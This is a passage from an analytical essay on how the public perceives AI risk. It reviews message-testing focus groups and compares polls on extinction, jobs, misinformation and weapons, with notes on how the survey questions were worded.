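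The paper doesn't name a funder. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public involved in AI policy, and the others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They also want rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, but propose to win support for those rules by campaigning about jobs and children first. The result suits this strategy, but people who worry about extinction had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail.

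They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They argue that it did so because nuclear destruction was not remote in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, stories of AI doom might become more persuasive once something resembling them has happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a poll by The Argument, asked what would make the public care more about AI and worried that the answer was "a crisis".

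The research firm Engagious found some evidence for this almost by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. The July script argued that AI could be catastrophic because Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced those warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the message became much more persuasive.

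The new script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Participants then mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the admission may have given them a familiar reference point. Making such an admission is roughly what skluug recommended in the argument about *The Terminator*, and it evidently didn't make the participants dismiss the danger as a film plot. They seem to have used films much as the Hungarian students did, as a quick way to describe something they were already discussing.

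Engagious changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much the admission helped. The August script added the real incident and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing". A fair test would give some groups the incident without the mention of Hollywood. The note doesn't include the number of participants or the name of the funder, though the aim was plainly to find a message that supports regulation.

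Engagious also found in July that people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners who only want support for rules may therefore not need people to picture one.

### What the polls ask

By September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and new warnings from inside the industry, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that they were worried about AI. Among the polls below, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about human survival in September, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about jobs in March. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers misinformation, though it asks about technology in general. The question about weapons is older and comes from the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025),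 published by the advocacy group Demand Progress.

| Danger | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Jobs | Will advances in AI decrease the number of job opportunities, increase it or not make much difference? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 70% decrease, up from 56% in April 2025 |
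| Misinformation | How concerned are you about technology's effect on misinformation? (YouGov) | 84% very or somewhat concerned |
| Weapons | Could AI be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance by developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users? (Demand Progress) | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |

These percentages can't be used to rank the dangers, because the questions measure different things. People were asked what they expect to happen to jobs, but only what could happen with weapons. The weapons question also covers blackmail, a very different danger, so someone thinking only of blackmail would have answered yes. It also doesn't specify whether people would develop the weapons, which would be misuse, or the AI would, as in a machine-discovery story.

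Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because people may say they are very concerned about extinction either because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoided this problem by asking Americans which things were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and letting them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* gave people in several Western countries a similar list, and only 9% to 16% chose robots or AI. Many people evidently worry about AI when asked about it alone, but think of other dangers first when they can choose. The American survey predates the events of 2026, however, and the answers might be different now.

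Headlines can make people seem more certain of the danger than they are. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a mid-September survey for Politico. The 63% combines three answers that The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives separately: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26%, the largest of the three groups, saw a moderate risk.

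The change in people's fears over time also raises doubts about how much films contribute to them. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups grew up with much the same films, so politics or the news is a more likely reason for the difference.

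People may worry less about AI's dangers to themselves than about its dangers to society. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% considered it that risky for themselves. Hardly any of the polls cover harm to the machines. A study by Clearer Thinking did, and of the 16 concerns it listed, people worried least that AI systems might suffer.

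Some survey questions don't show what people fear about AI. In King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), 41% of the 2,000 people surveyed in Britain agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". They could have been thinking of their jobs, their children or a hostile AI like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

Quinnipiac's September poll came closer to measuring which dangers people picture. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults that month, found that most people worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Americans still worry more about misuse after more than fifty years of watching machines rebel on screen.

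None of these pollsters asked how people think AI would do the harm. Quinnipiac asked who or what would be behind it, but either answer could involve a new virus, a hacked power grid or a missile launch. A pollster could ask people who fear for human survival to describe in their own words what they think would happen. If many of them described a weapon that an AI had invented, that would suggest machine-discovery stories had shaped their fears, though it wouldn't show whether they got the idea from a film, a news report or a joke.
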